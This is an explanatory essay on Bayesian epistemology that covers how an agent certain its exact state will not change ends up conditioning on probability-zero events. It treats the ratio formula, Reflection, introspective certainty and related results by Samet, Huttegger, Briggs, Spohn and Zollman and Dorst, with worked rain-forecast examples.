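# Conditioning on probability-zero events when an agent predicts its own exact state

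## How does a Bayesian agent update, and how can it have beliefs about its own beliefs?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent's degrees of belief should fit together and change with evidence. Its usual examples concern the outside world, such as a die, the weather or a theory of gravitation, but an agent can also have beliefs about itself, including its current and future beliefs. If it is completely certain of its future beliefs and turns out to be wrong, it has to update on an event to which it gave probability zero, and the standard update rule then requires dividing zero by zero. The literature on this problem is spread across probability theory, epistemology and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners.

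### Updating by conditionalization

An agent's *credence* in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. We represent the possibilities as a set of worlds, exactly one of which is actual. A proposition, which probability theorists call an event, is the set of worlds in which it is true. The agent's *credence function* P assigns a credence to each proposition, and the agent's *exact state* at a time is this whole function, specified without error.

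The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents two norms as the core of the Bayesian view. Probabilism requires P to be a probability function: no credence is negative, the set of all worlds gets 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. The other norm governs learning, and it needs the notion of conditional probability. The probability of A given E is

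P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

This is the *ratio formula*. *Conditionalization* is the rule that after learning E and nothing else, the agent's new credence in A should be its old credence in A given E.

A fair die has landed out of sight, and an agent gives credence 1/6 to each face. A friend who can see it reports that the number is even, so the agent drops its credence in 1, 3 and 5 to zero. Its credences in 2, 4 and 6 add up to 1/2, so it doubles each of them to bring the total back to 1, which gives each of these faces 1/3. Its credence that the number is at least 4 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, since 4 and 6 are both still possible, and the formula gives the same answer: (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3. The rescaling leaves the odds between 4 and 6 unchanged, which seems right, because the friend's report did not favour one over the other.

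The ratio has no value when P(E) = 0. "A and E" can be true only where E is true, so its probability is also 0 and the formula yields 0/0. Multiplying both sides by P(E) does not help, because x × 0 = 0 for every number x, and so any credence in A would satisfy the equation.

Conditionalization also preserves certainty. If P(C) = 1 and P(E) > 0, then "E and not C" has probability 0, so P(C and E) = P(E) and P(C | E) = 1. The same argument applies to each later piece of evidence that has positive probability when it arrives. Zeros persist for the same reason. If the friend misread the die and the agent now walks over and sees a five, the agent has a problem. It gave "the die shows a five" probability zero when it accepted the report, so it cannot conditionalize on the five, and no sequence of ordinary updates can raise that probability.

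Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must keep its certainties forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews some problem cases. In William Talbott's, a man eating spaghetti is certain of what he is eating, but a year later he has no idea what he ate that evening. In Frank Arntzenius's, a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountain road, knowing that the guardians would have given her the same memories had she come by sea. When she arrives, her credence that she took the mountain road reasonably drops from 1 to 1/2, although she has forgotten nothing. Some philosophers have proposed more general update rules that let an agent lose certainties, which an agent that only conditionalizes can never do.

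### Probability zero is not impossibility

A *null event* is one to which the agent's credence function gives probability zero. An impossible event is always null, because it contains no worlds, but a null event can be possible. The standard example is a point picked at random from the interval between 0 and 1, with no part of the interval favoured. The probability that the point lies between a and b is the length b − a. So the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although every interval around 0.5, however narrow, has positive probability. The same is true of every other number in the interval. One of these null events must happen, because some number must be picked.

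A less even distribution would not get rid of this. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, gives a short proof. Among events that exclude one another, at most one can have probability 1, at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have probability 1/n or more. Counting up in this way through all n takes in every event with positive probability, so there are at most countably many of them, whereas the points of an interval are uncountable. The argument does not depend on what the points represent. An agent's credence in rain could be any number from 0 to 1, so an agent that distinguishes all these possible states of itself must leave nearly all of them without positive probability. (This assumes that credences are ordinary real numbers; some philosophers allow infinitely small ones.)

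Hájek thinks that many questions about what follows from a null event plainly have answers. If the random point is either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it is 1/4 is surely 1/2, though the condition has probability zero. He also gives a finite case, which doesn't rely on intuitions about infinite sets. After conditionalizing on a report about a die, an agent gives probability zero to an outcome that the report rules out, but it should still give that outcome probability 1 *on the supposition that it occurred*. Hájek calls this the zero denominator problem and concludes that the ratio formula cannot be what conditional probability means.

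The finite case is convincing but limited. In the example above, it shows that the agent should believe the number is odd, given that it is odd, but not how the agent should then divide its credence among 1, 3 and 5. Before the friend's report, the agent gave these numbers equal credence. Afterwards, its credence function assigns zero to each of them, so the old proportions can't be recovered from it.

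### How a belief can be an event

So far the worlds have specified only how dice and random points come out. But a world is a full description of how things are, so it must also include what the agent believes. *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities* (Samet, 2000) sets out the standard way to include this, which is to attach to each world a probability function over all the worlds that gives the agent's credences at that world. John Harsanyi introduced this device in the 1960s to model games whose players are unsure of one another's beliefs. With these functions, "the agent's credence in A is at least p" is the set of worlds whose attached function gives A a probability of at least p. This set is an event, so the agent can have a credence in it.

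Four worlds are enough for an example. Each fixes tomorrow's weather and the agent's present state, which is either q or r.

| World | Weather | Agent's state | Credence in w1 | Credence in w2 | Credence in w3 | Credence in w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | rain | q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| w2 | dry | q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| w3 | rain | r | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| w4 | dry | r | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

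"It will rain" is the event containing w1 and w3, and "My credence function is q" is the event containing w1 and w2. An agent in state q has credence 0.3 in rain, all of it on w1. It also has credence 1 that its credence in rain is 0.3, because that proposition is true in w1 and w2, and the agent assigns all its probability to those two worlds.

q is a distribution over worlds that contain q, but this apparent circularity causes no problem in the table. The third column uses "q" only as a name, the numbers to its right define the function it stands for, and one can fill in all the entries together.

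### Certainty about the present and certainty about the future

An agent has *introspective certainty* when it gives probability one to the true description of its own present credences. The agent in the table has it in all four worlds. Samet observes that models in economics and game theory almost always assume it. Van Fraassen (1995) makes a similar assumption in one of his derivations in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, where a person's opinion about his own current opinions is entirely correct.

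The probability axioms do not require an agent to be certain of its own credences. If the numbers for state q were 0.15, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.35, the agent's credence in rain would still be 0.3, but it would give only probability 1/2 to being in state q, so it would be unsure what its own credence in rain is. This may be odd, but the numbers satisfy the axioms because they are non-negative and add up to 1.

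The word "true" in the definition also matters. If we restore q and change the numbers for state r to 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, then in w3 the agent has credence 0.8 in rain but is certain that it is in state q, and hence that its credence in rain is 0.3. Samet shows that such an agent can even be certain that it is introspective when it is not.

Everything so far concerns a single moment, but we can add time by letting each world also fix the agent's state at some later date. In van Fraassen's notation, P expresses the agent's present opinion, while a lowercase p with a date describes the agent as having a certain opinion at that date. For example, P(p₁(rain) = 0.6) = 0.4 means that the agent now gives probability 0.4 to its having credence 0.6 in rain at time 1. An agent has *certainty of no change* when it gives probability one to the claim that its later state will equal its present state.

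An agent can be certain of its present credences and also certain that they will change. For example, an agent might know that its credence in rain is exactly 0.3 and be about to read a weather forecast. It gives probability 0.4 to a wet forecast, which would raise its credence in rain to 0.6, and probability 0.6 to a dry one, which would lower it to 0.1. Either way, its credence will no longer be 0.3. Its present credence is the probability-weighted average of the two it may come to have (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3), and van Fraassen points out that the same holds for any agent that plans to conditionalize.

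The implication fails in the other direction too. The agent that is unsure whether it is in state q or state r could still be sure that it will stay in whichever state it is in. Only an agent with both kinds of certainty gives probability one to a *particular* exact state at the later time, and therefore probability zero to every other state.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians usually treat receiving no evidence as a limiting case of conditionalization, in which the agent learns only a logical truth and keeps all its credences. An agent that is sure it will receive no evidence and will follow this rule is therefore sure that its state will not change. Real reasoners can't justifiably be this sure, because a calculation alone can change their state. In 1915, Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had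 known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without making any new observations.

Suppose an agent is certain that its exact state will not change, but the state does change and the agent notices. The ratio formula has no value for what the agent has just learned, so what should it believe next?

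## Why does certainty that one's state will not change lead to an update on a probability-zero event?

Suppose an agent expects a weather forecast and will conditionalize on it, but is certain that its exact state an hour from now will be the same as it is now.

### The rain forecast, step by step

The agent's credence in rain is 0.3. Within the hour a weather office will issue a forecast, which will be either wet or dry. The office issues a wet forecast with probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it is not. The agent's credence that the forecast will be wet is therefore

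0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38.

The forecast turns out to be wet. A wet forecast had probability 0.38, and rain together with a wet forecast had probability 0.24, so the agent's new credence in rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This is an ordinary update, because the wet forecast had positive probability.

But the agent's state has now changed, which it was certain would not happen. Let N be the event that the agent ends the hour in this new state (the whole credence function, not just the 0.63). The agent gave N probability zero, and conditioning on the forecast leaves it at zero, because P(N | wet) = 0 / 0.38 = 0. So the agent now has credence 0.63 in rain and is certain that its credence in rain is 0.3. If it never examines itself, it can keep this false belief about itself and still have a sensible opinion about the weather. If it does examine itself and observes N, it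 needs a credence in rain given N, and the ratio formula yields 0/0.

### One event with two probabilities

The agent gave a wet forecast probability 0.38. Because it was certain its state would not change, it gave probability 0 to N, the event that it reaches its new state. But the agent reaches that state if and only if the forecast is wet, so the wet forecast and N happen in the same worlds and are the same event. No probability function can give one event both 0.38 and 0.

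The table shows the two sets of probabilities that the agent has mixed up. (After a dry forecast, its credence in rain would be 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.)

| Forecast | Credence in rain an hour later | Probability if the agent will conditionalize | Probability if its state will not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| dry | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0 |
| dry | 0.3 | 0 | 0.62 |

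Each column of probabilities adds up to 1, and an agent could coherently adopt either. With the "will conditionalize" column, the agent has no problem. When it hears the wet forecast, its credence in N rises to 0.38 / 0.38 = 1, so it already knows its new state and learns nothing more by looking. With the "will not change" column, the agent thinks it may well hear a wet forecast and is sure it would ignore the forecast. It is wrong about this, because it does conditionalize. The essay *Reflective Bayesianism* criticises an argument in decision theory for similarly confusing what an agent does with what it expects itself to do.

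An agent that uses one column for the weather and the other for itself can be made to lose money. It will pay 38 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the forecast is wet. It will also give away a ticket that obliges it to pay a dollar if N happens, because it is certain it will never have to pay. If the forecast is wet, the agent collects a dollar and owes a dollar, and if the forecast is dry, neither ticket pays, so it loses 38 cents either way. Van Fraassen no longer rests his case on betting arguments, though he thinks they are useful for revealing a problem. Here the problem is that the agent has put two prices on the same event.

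### A theorem on certainty of no change

The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers. Let P be the agent's present credence function, and let E₁, E₂, and so on be a finite or countable list of possible findings. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent will learn which. Suppose that P gives probability one to both of these claims:

- Whichever finding Eᵢ is true, the agent's later state will be P(· | Eᵢ), its present credence function conditionalized on Eᵢ.
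- The agent's later state will be P.

The second claim combines certainty of no change with introspective certainty.

1. Take any finding Eᵢ with positive probability. Both claims have probability one, so the probability that Eᵢ is true and both claims hold is just P(Eᵢ). This is positive, so there is at least one world where all of this is the case.
2. In that world, the agent's later state is P(· | Eᵢ) and is also P. These must be the same function, which means that learning Eᵢ would leave every credence as it was.
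3. One of those credences is the credence in Eᵢ itself. Learning Eᵢ raises it to 1, so it must have been 1 already.
4. The findings exclude one another, so only one of them can have probability 1. All the others have probability 0.

An agent that knows it will conditionalize can be certain that its state will not change only if it is certain what it will learn. Learning what it expects will not change its state, but learning anything else would require it to update on an event to which it had assigned probability zero.

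If the agent is going to learn an exact real number, such as a temperature, every possible reading may have probability zero, but a similar argument still works. Once the agent has the reading, its credence that the temperature is above 20 degrees will be either 0 or 1. If the agent is certain that this credence will not change, it must be 0 or 1 already. The same is true of every other threshold. As the threshold rises, the credence can only switch from 1 to 0 at one temperature, so the agent must already give that temperature probability one.

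Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, conditions on the agent's own later beliefs instead of a list of findings. He imagines asking John about two events. Given that next month John will put their probabilities at no less than 0.3 and 0.8, does he agree now that they are at least that high? John should say yes, because by supposing that he will have those beliefs he puts himself in the position of someone who has them. Samet proves that an agent answers yes to all such questions, whenever the conditional probabilities exist, if and only if it is certain of its later credences once it has them (except perhaps in a set of worlds with total probability zero) and its present credences are the probability-weighted average of the later ones it might have.

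The averaging condition implies that if an agent of Samet's kind is certain of its exact later state, it is certain that its state will not change. If only one later state has any probability, the average is that state, so it must be the same as the present one. For example, an agent whose present credence in rain is 0.3 cannot be certain that its later credence will be 0.63.

In Samet's account, conditioning on one's own state is also normal, because the state reveals the evidence. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) makes this point about agents that are certain of their own updated credences, which must be able to infer the set of worlds that would produce those credences. In the rain example, an agent that sees that its credence is 0.63 can infer that the forecast was wet, as long as its model of itself connects that credence to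 the forecast.

Samet's condition applies only where the conditional probability exists. Van Fraassen puts the same restriction on *Reflection*, his principle that one's credence in A, given that one's later credence in A will be x, should be x. The agent in the example satisfies Reflection. Its credence in rain, given that this credence will stay at 0.3, is 0.3. It has no credence in rain given that this credence will move to 0.63, so that case cannot violate the principle.

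Classic betting arguments don't fill this gap either. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, discusses the prominent argument that an agent who updates by any rule other than conditionalization will accept a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. But *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* notes that the original theorems, by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, cover only evidence with a prior probability above zero, so they give the agent no reason to prefer any particular credence in rain once it has observed N.

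### Three ways to end up in a state one had ruled out

Suppose we know only that an agent was certain of staying at 0.3 and now finds itself at 0.63. We can't tell what it should believe about rain, because that depends on how it changed.

In the original example, the error is in the *self-model*, the part of the agent's probability distribution that predicts its own states or actions. The agent formed its self-model separately from its model of the evidence, perhaps by assuming its present state would continue, and the two are inconsistent. The wet forecast supports a credence of 0.63 in rain, so the agent should keep that credence and give up the prediction about itself.

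The agent could have avoided the conflict by deriving both models from one distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that do this. Each agent spreads its credence over whole universes that generate both its actions and its observations, and it updates its credences by Bayes' rule. Its self-model, which here predicts its next action, and its model of the environment both come from this mixture, so they cannot give the same event different probabilities. Both could still be inaccurate, for instance if none of the universes describes the agent correctly.

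Two of the proposed remedies, putting dates on beliefs and accepting approximate self-knowledge, address this case because they concern what a self-model should contain. A rule for updating on null events would let the agent update after it observed N, but would not stop it from putting two prices on one event.

Alternatively, the evidence itself may have had probability zero. Suppose the agent was certain that the office was closed and that no forecast would come. It can then coherently be certain that its state will not change. If a wet forecast arrives anyway, the agent can't conditionalize on it, even before considering its own state, because P(wet) = 0. The ratio formula can't take the agent to 0.63 as before, even though that may seem the obvious answer. That calculation uses the office's 0.8 and 0.2, which are probabilities of a wet forecast given that the office issues one. The agent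 gave that condition probability zero, so the formula can't recover these figures from P.

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives a more realistic case. A scientist conditionalizes on the outcome of an experiment and later learns that her laboratory assistant misreported a measurement. Like the agent whose friend misread the die, she can't undo her certainty by ordinary updating. Rescorla proposes to let her conditionalize on the null event, because certainties need not survive that kind of update. Given that the outcome was different, she should clearly not remain certain of the reported one. But her unconditional credences then no longer determine her new ones, so the model must also specify her conditional credences.

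*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise causal models, treats surprise as conditioning on an event of probability zero. One of its agents is certain which variables influence which, but not of the exact equations. It learns about the equations by standard updating and reconsiders the direction of influence only when it can't otherwise explain the data. Another agent gives some credence to every possible model, so it is never surprised. The first agent corresponds to one of the remedies for evidence of probability zero, which is to take conditional probability as basic so that it is defined even for such evidence. The second corresponds to another remedy, giving every possibility a small positive probability in advance.

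Finally, an agent's state can change without any evidence. A hardware fault or a drug could move the agent's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63 even if no forecast arrives. Spohn (2023) mentions forgetting, tiredness, brainwashing and drugs as reasons why one's future self is not always better informed. In van Fraassen's main example, Ulysses knows that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous, but expects to believe, while he hears the Sirens, that it will bring him peace and happiness.

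An agent that finds out that a fault raised its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63 should go back to 0.3 if it can, since the fault had nothing to do with the weather. If the forecast raised it instead, the agent should stay at 0.63. The agent observes the same change in both cases, so it can't tell from this observation alone what it should believe. For severe cases, van Fraassen replies that a person who is no longer in control of his judgment has no genuine opinions for Reflection to apply to. This may save Reflection from the counterexample, but it doesn't help someone who notices that his credence has moved and has to decide whether to trust it.

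Changing credences without new evidence is not always harmful, as Einstein's calculation about Mercury's orbit shows. *Reflective Bayesianism* adds the case of an agent that has to factor numbers and may reasonably prefer the output of an accurate factoring program to its own credences.

A joint model of evidence and self can handle changes of this kind only if it includes faults and calculations among the possible causes. If the agent gives these causes small positive probabilities, or has basic conditional probabilities for them, it can update when it notices the change. The result will be only as good as the agent's prior opinion about how such changes relate to the weather. If a fault also damages the agent's memory, the agent may no longer have the old credences that conditionalization starts from.

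### Would a rational agent ever be certain of no change?

One objection is that the problem is artificial, because a rational agent would never be certain that its state will stay the same. The theorem gives this objection considerable support. If an agent is 99% sure that the office is closed, and it notices that an hour has passed without a forecast, its credence that no forecast would come rises from 0.99 to 1. Its exact state has changed, even if its credence in rain has not. In general, if an agent knows that it will conditionalize on one of a list of findings, and none of them has probability one, it should be certain that its exact state will change, even if one of the findings is almost certain.

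Conditionalizing on new evidence would change the agent's exact state even if the agent regarded all evidence as irrelevant. A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* describes a process that believes everything is independent of everything else and therefore never updates. Such a process would keep its credence in rain at 0.3 whatever the forecast. But if it conditionalized on the forecast, it would become certain that the office had issued it, and its exact state would change. Schwarz, in *How to change one's mind*, makes the related point that one never learns something new without also changing one's situation.

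Trusting one's own rationality also does not require certainty that one's state will not change. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should say that, forewarned, she will take care to change her mind about materialism only for good reasons. This commitment leaves open whether she will change her mind.

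So the objection is right about agents that expect to learn something and understand how they will respond, but it does not cover every case. An agent that is certain the office is closed breaks no law of probability, and calling it irrational would require a further norm against giving probability zero to anything possible. An agent can also give probability zero to a possibility it has never considered, because none of its hypotheses includes it. *Unintended Consequences* cites experiments by Bramley and colleagues (2017) which suggest that people settle on a single causal model after each observation. If people do the same with models of themselves, they will rule out many of their own possible future states without reason.

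Even an agent that fully expects to change may have to update on a probability-zero event. If the forecast gives the chance of rain as an exact real number, the agent may have uncountably many possible later states, and by Hájek's counting argument nearly all of them have probability zero. Samet therefore defined a Bayesian agent by requiring only that the later states average out to the prior. He could not require each later state to equal the prior conditionalized on the agent's being in that state, because the ratio formula gives no value when the state has probability zero. The averaging requirement constrains the later states as a group, but one can change any single state of probability zero without affecting the average.

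## Does putting dates on beliefs remove the problem?

The simplest reply is that the agent has confused two propositions. The agent is rightly certain of the first, "At time 0, my credence in rain is 0.3", which stays true after the credence moves to 0.63. It never had a reason to be certain of the second, "At time 1, my credence in rain is 0.3", because it expected a forecast. So an agent that puts dates on its beliefs about itself can change its mind without giving up any certainty.

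### The rain example with dates

Let time 0 be the start of the hour and time 1 the end. As before, P is the agent's present credence function, here at time 0, and p₀ and p₁ appear in propositions about its credences at the two times. The agent knows how reliable the weather office is and expects to conditionalize. At time 0 it therefore gives these probabilities to the four possible outcomes:

| Forecast | Weather | Credence in rain at time 0 | Credence in rain at time 1 | Probability |
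|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | rain | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| wet | no rain | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| dry | rain | 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.06 |
| dry | no rain | 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.56 |

The credence at time 0 is the same in every row, so the agent is certain of it. The credence at time 1 will be 0.63 with probability 0.38 and 0.097 with probability 0.62. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3.

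Suppose that at time 1 the agent knows what time it is and observes that its credence in rain is 0.63. At time 0, this observation had probability 0.38, and rain together with this observation had probability 0.24. The ratio formula gives 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, which matches the credence the agent observed, so no problem arises. The agent is still certain that its credence at time 0 was 0.3, because that is true in both remaining rows.

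The match between the two numbers is an instance of Reflection, which in this notation is

P(A | p₁(A) = x) = x.

An agent that satisfies Reflection treats its later self as an expert. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) shows that such an agent also remembers its earlier state perfectly, if it is always certain of its present state and applies Reflection to propositions about itself and not only about the outside world. At time 0 it gives probability 1 to "my state at time 0 is P". Conditioning on any later state that has positive probability leaves this at 1, so by Reflection the later state must also give it probability 1. Spohn finds this result suspiciously strong, but replies that an agent that has become unsure of its former state must have forgotten something, and that Reflection was never meant to cover agents that forget.

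Dates do not guarantee a good self-model. An agent can date all its beliefs and still be certain that its credence at time 1 will be 0.3, which leaves it no better off than before. But dates do remove one bad reason for this certainty, which is reading "my credence is 0.3" as if it also covered the future.

### From conditionalization to Reflection

In the table, Reflection holds because the agent expects to conditionalize. Van Fraassen argued that any agent who conditionalizes must satisfy Reflection. At time 1 such an agent will have one of the functions P(· | E), where E is one of the findings it might make. These findings form a partition, so exactly one of them is true. By the laws of probability, P(A) is a weighted average of the values P(A | E), so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Van Fraassen calls this the General Reflection Principle: my present opinion must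 lie within the range of the opinions I think I may come to have.

To get from this range to an exact equation, he fixes a value x and defines a quantity. If the later credence in A is x, the quantity is 1 − x when A is true and −x when A is false. Otherwise it is 0. An agent that knows its own credences at time 1 will then have an expectation of zero for this quantity, because x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0. The agent can foresee this at time 0, so by General Reflection its present expectation must also be zero. If the condition p₁(A) = x has positive probability, it follows that P(A | p₁(A) = x) = x.

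Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, found a gap in the first half of this argument. If we know that an agent conditionalizes, we can work out which opinions it *might actually* reach, but General Reflection is about the opinions it *thinks* it might reach. Suppose the agent in the rain example will in fact conditionalize, but wrongly believes that its credence will be 0.9 after a wet forecast and 0.4 after a dry one. Its current credence of 0.3 lies between the credences it might actually reach, 0.63 and 0.097, but not between the ones it expects. It therefore violates General Reflection even though it conditionalizes perfectly.

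Three further conditions close the gap:

- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns.
- It has introspective certainty now.
- It is certain that it will have introspective certainty later.

Reflection follows from these assumptions in a few steps. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize, so it is certain that its later state will be p₀(· | E), where E is whatever it learns. Because it has introspective certainty now, it knows that p₀ is P, and so knows which credences each finding would lead to. (An agent without this knowledge might be sure that it will conditionalize and still expect a wet forecast to take its credence to 0.9, because it is wrong about its present conditional credences.) Because it is also certain that it will have introspective certainty later, it reaches the state P(· | E) exactly when E is true, apart from cases with total probability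 zero. Conditioning on the later state is therefore the same as conditioning on E, and gives A the probability P(A | E), which is the later credence in A. If several later states share the same credence x in A, the average over them is also x.

Later introspective certainty has this effect because of the dates. The agent has exactly one state at time 1, so in each world exactly one proposition of the form "my state at time 1 is q" is true. These propositions therefore form a partition. Undated descriptions do not behave this way, since "my credence is now 0.3" can be true in the morning and false in the afternoon. An agent that is always certain of its own state knows at time 1 which member of the partition is true.

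*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives a coin example in which the agent lacks this certainty. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent will learn that it did. If it lands tails, the agent will learn nothing and keep its credence of 0.5 in heads. The agent's possible findings, "heads" and "heads or tails", overlap. Its later credences in heads average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but its present credence is 0.5, so Reflection fails.

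But an agent that knew all this about itself and could see its own credences would not stay at 0.5 after tails. It would notice that it was unsure, remember that it would have been sure if the coin had landed heads, and conclude that the coin had landed tails. To remain at 0.5, it must be unsure what its own credence is. The same is true whenever findings overlap, meaning that E can be true in a world where the agent learns something different. An agent that learns E must then give some probability to that world, and so to being in a state it is not in.

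Philosophers disagree about whether an agent always knows its own credences. Weisberg thinks the conditions assume too much about our introspective access, and concludes that neither conditionalization nor Reflection implies the other. Spohn, by contrast, takes credences to be conscious states like pains, so a person who doesn't know his precise credence in rain doesn't have one. Zollman and Dorst point out that an agent could also find out its credences by watching which bets it accepts. If it knows that it reliably acts on its credences, it will learn them as soon as it does something that reveals them. They conclude that an agent can stay ignorant of its credences only if there is some noise between them and its actions, for example if an agent with credence 0.4 sometimes bets as if it were 0.5. So an idealised agent can have the certainty that this derivation needs, but a person probably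 has it only approximately.

### Learning without a proposition that one has learned

In the rain example, we can say what the agent learned: the forecast was wet. Samet is interested in cases where we can't. A short conversation may greatly change how honest we think a stranger is, even though we can't name any fact we learned from it. Samet's question to John therefore mentions only John's later beliefs, not evidence.

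It matters that Samet asks John about two events at once, because questions about one event at a time can fail to reveal that an agent is unsure of its own state. In a small example close to one of Samet's, an agent gives probability 1/3 to each of three worlds. Its later credences will be split equally between worlds 1 and 2 if world 1 is actual, between worlds 2 and 3 if world 2 is actual, and between worlds 3 and 1 if world 3 is actual, so it will be unsure of its own state in every world. This agent satisfies Reflection for every single event. For instance, it will have credence 1/2 in world 1 if either world 1 or world 3 is actual, and given that one of those two is actual, the probability of world 1 is 1/2. But it will have credence 1/2 in both world 1 and world 2 only if world 1 is actual. Given those two later credences, the present probability of world 2 is therefore 0 rather than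 1/2, and Reflection fails.

Samet's theorem reverses the textbook account, in which an agent first becomes certain of a fact and then changes its other credences. In the theorem, the only thing the agent is guaranteed to be certain of is its own new credences, and Samet regards this certainty as a result of the change, not its cause. This account suits an agent that discovers its own state by looking, since "my credence at time 1 is 0.63" can serve as evidence even if the agent doesn't know what changed that credence. Samet notes that Haim Gaifman had obtained very similar results in 1988.

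Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks whether some proposition *could* have been the evidence, even if the agent cannot express it. He extends a 1982 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell from one later credence function to a set of possible ones. We want to add new propositions to the agent's space of possibilities, without changing its old credences, so that each possible later function results from conditionalizing on one of the new propositions. Huttegger proves that we can do this if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the later functions.

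One direction is the familiar fact that conditionalizing on a partition always yields later functions that average out to the prior. For the other direction, he pairs each world with each later function, which serves as a label. The probability of a labelled world is the function's weight times the probability that the function gives to the world. Suppose we know only that an agent's credence in rain is 0.3 and will become 0.63 or 0.097. The weights must then be 0.38 and 0.62 for the average to be 0.3. "Rain" with the label for 0.63 gets 0.38 × 0.63 = 0.24, and the other three combinations get 0.14, 0.06 and 0.56. These are the probabilities in the table above, with labels in place of the wet and dry forecasts.

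However, the labels are a mathematical device and need not stand for anything the agent could have observed. Huttegger describes an agent with two possible later states, in each of which it gives probability 9/10 to being in the other. If the agent's prior lies between its two possible later sets of probabilities, his theorem lets us represent the change as conditionalization, but in either state the agent is badly wrong about which state it is in. He therefore treats averaging as at most a necessary condition for rational learning.

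### Later states with probability zero

Dates do not help the agent that was certain the weather office was closed. It gave probability 1 to "my credence in rain at time 1 is 0.3", so when its credence at time 1 turns out to be 0.63, the formula again yields 0/0 and Reflection does not apply.

Diaconis and Zabell's theorem is more informative about this case. When there are finitely many worlds, one can represent a change from one credence function to another as conditionalization if and only if the new function gives zero to every world that had zero before. If we look only at the weather, the agent passes this test. Its credence moved from 0.3 to 0.63, and evidence with a prior probability as high as 0.475 (0.3 / 0.63) could have produced this change. But the agent's exact state also includes its beliefs about itself. It is now certain that its credence at time 1 is 0.63, which it had ruled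 out. So no evidence of positive probability could have taken it from its old exact state to its new one, however many propositions we add. Huttegger's extension to sets of later functions doesn't help, because a function can have weight zero in the average, and the theorem doesn't restrict such functions.

Zollman and Dorst describe an agent for which it is irrational to raise a credence from zero. This agent is certain that if a coin lands heads, it will recognise this. It also knows that if the coin lands tails, it will become unsure and give probability 1/2 to a world it now rules out, in which the coin landed heads and it failed to recognise this. The agent always knows its own credences, but they are unstable in a way it can foresee. A bookmaker can offer it one bet before the toss and one after, each of which looks favourable to the agent at the time. If it takes both, it loses a total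 of 1 dollar in each of the worlds it considered possible and 93 dollars in the world it had ruled out.

The agent that believed the office was closed, by contrast, gave no probability to the change. Zollman and Dorst do not count a loss as sure if it depends on a change that the agent could not have anticipated, such as secret interference by a neurosurgeon. Their betting argument therefore neither shows that this agent is incoherent nor supplies a new credence.

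A continuum of possible later states causes trouble for Reflection even if the agent makes no mistake. Suppose the agent's credence in rain at time 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. Each exact value then has probability zero, so the exact form of Reflection doesn't apply to any of them. Spohn adopts a repair by Brian Skyrms that uses intervals instead. Given that the later credence in A will lie in some interval, the present credence in A should lie in that interval too. For example, the later credence in rain has probability 1/30 of lying between 0.50 and 0.52, and given that it does, the present credence in rain should also be between 0.50 and 0.52.

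Samet's conditions also use bounds instead of exact values, which is why his theorem covers uncountable sets of worlds. Enough bounds together can specify the later credences in any finite list of events to any desired accuracy. Huttegger proves his results only for finite and countable sets of worlds and leaves the uncountable case open.

### Changes that do not come from learning

Reflection can give the wrong answer even when the later state has positive probability and the ratio formula works, as may happen with a drug or a fault. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. You are certain that you will have taken it by time 1. You can date your later confidence correctly and condition on it, but this should leave your credence that you can fly as low as it is now, whereas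 Reflection requires it to be 0.99.

Briggs therefore restricts Reflection to agents who are certain that they will update by conditionalization and that the evidence they update on will be true. The restricted principle follows from the probability axioms, introspective certainty and the assumption that the possible findings form a partition. Someone who violates unrestricted Reflection may just suspect that they will update in some other way or on false evidence. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence, since a person can have good evidence that they will take a drug or forget something. Rescorla likewise argues that violating Reflection does not by itself expose an agent to a sure loss.

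Few agents can be completely certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, so Briggs also gives a version for those that are not:

P(A | p₁(A) = x) = x − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects x to exceed the credence that its evidence would support. For example, you might expect a persuasive magician to make you certain that a coin landed heads, even though you know that he sometimes guesses and that his word supports a credence of only 0.95. Then D is 0.05.

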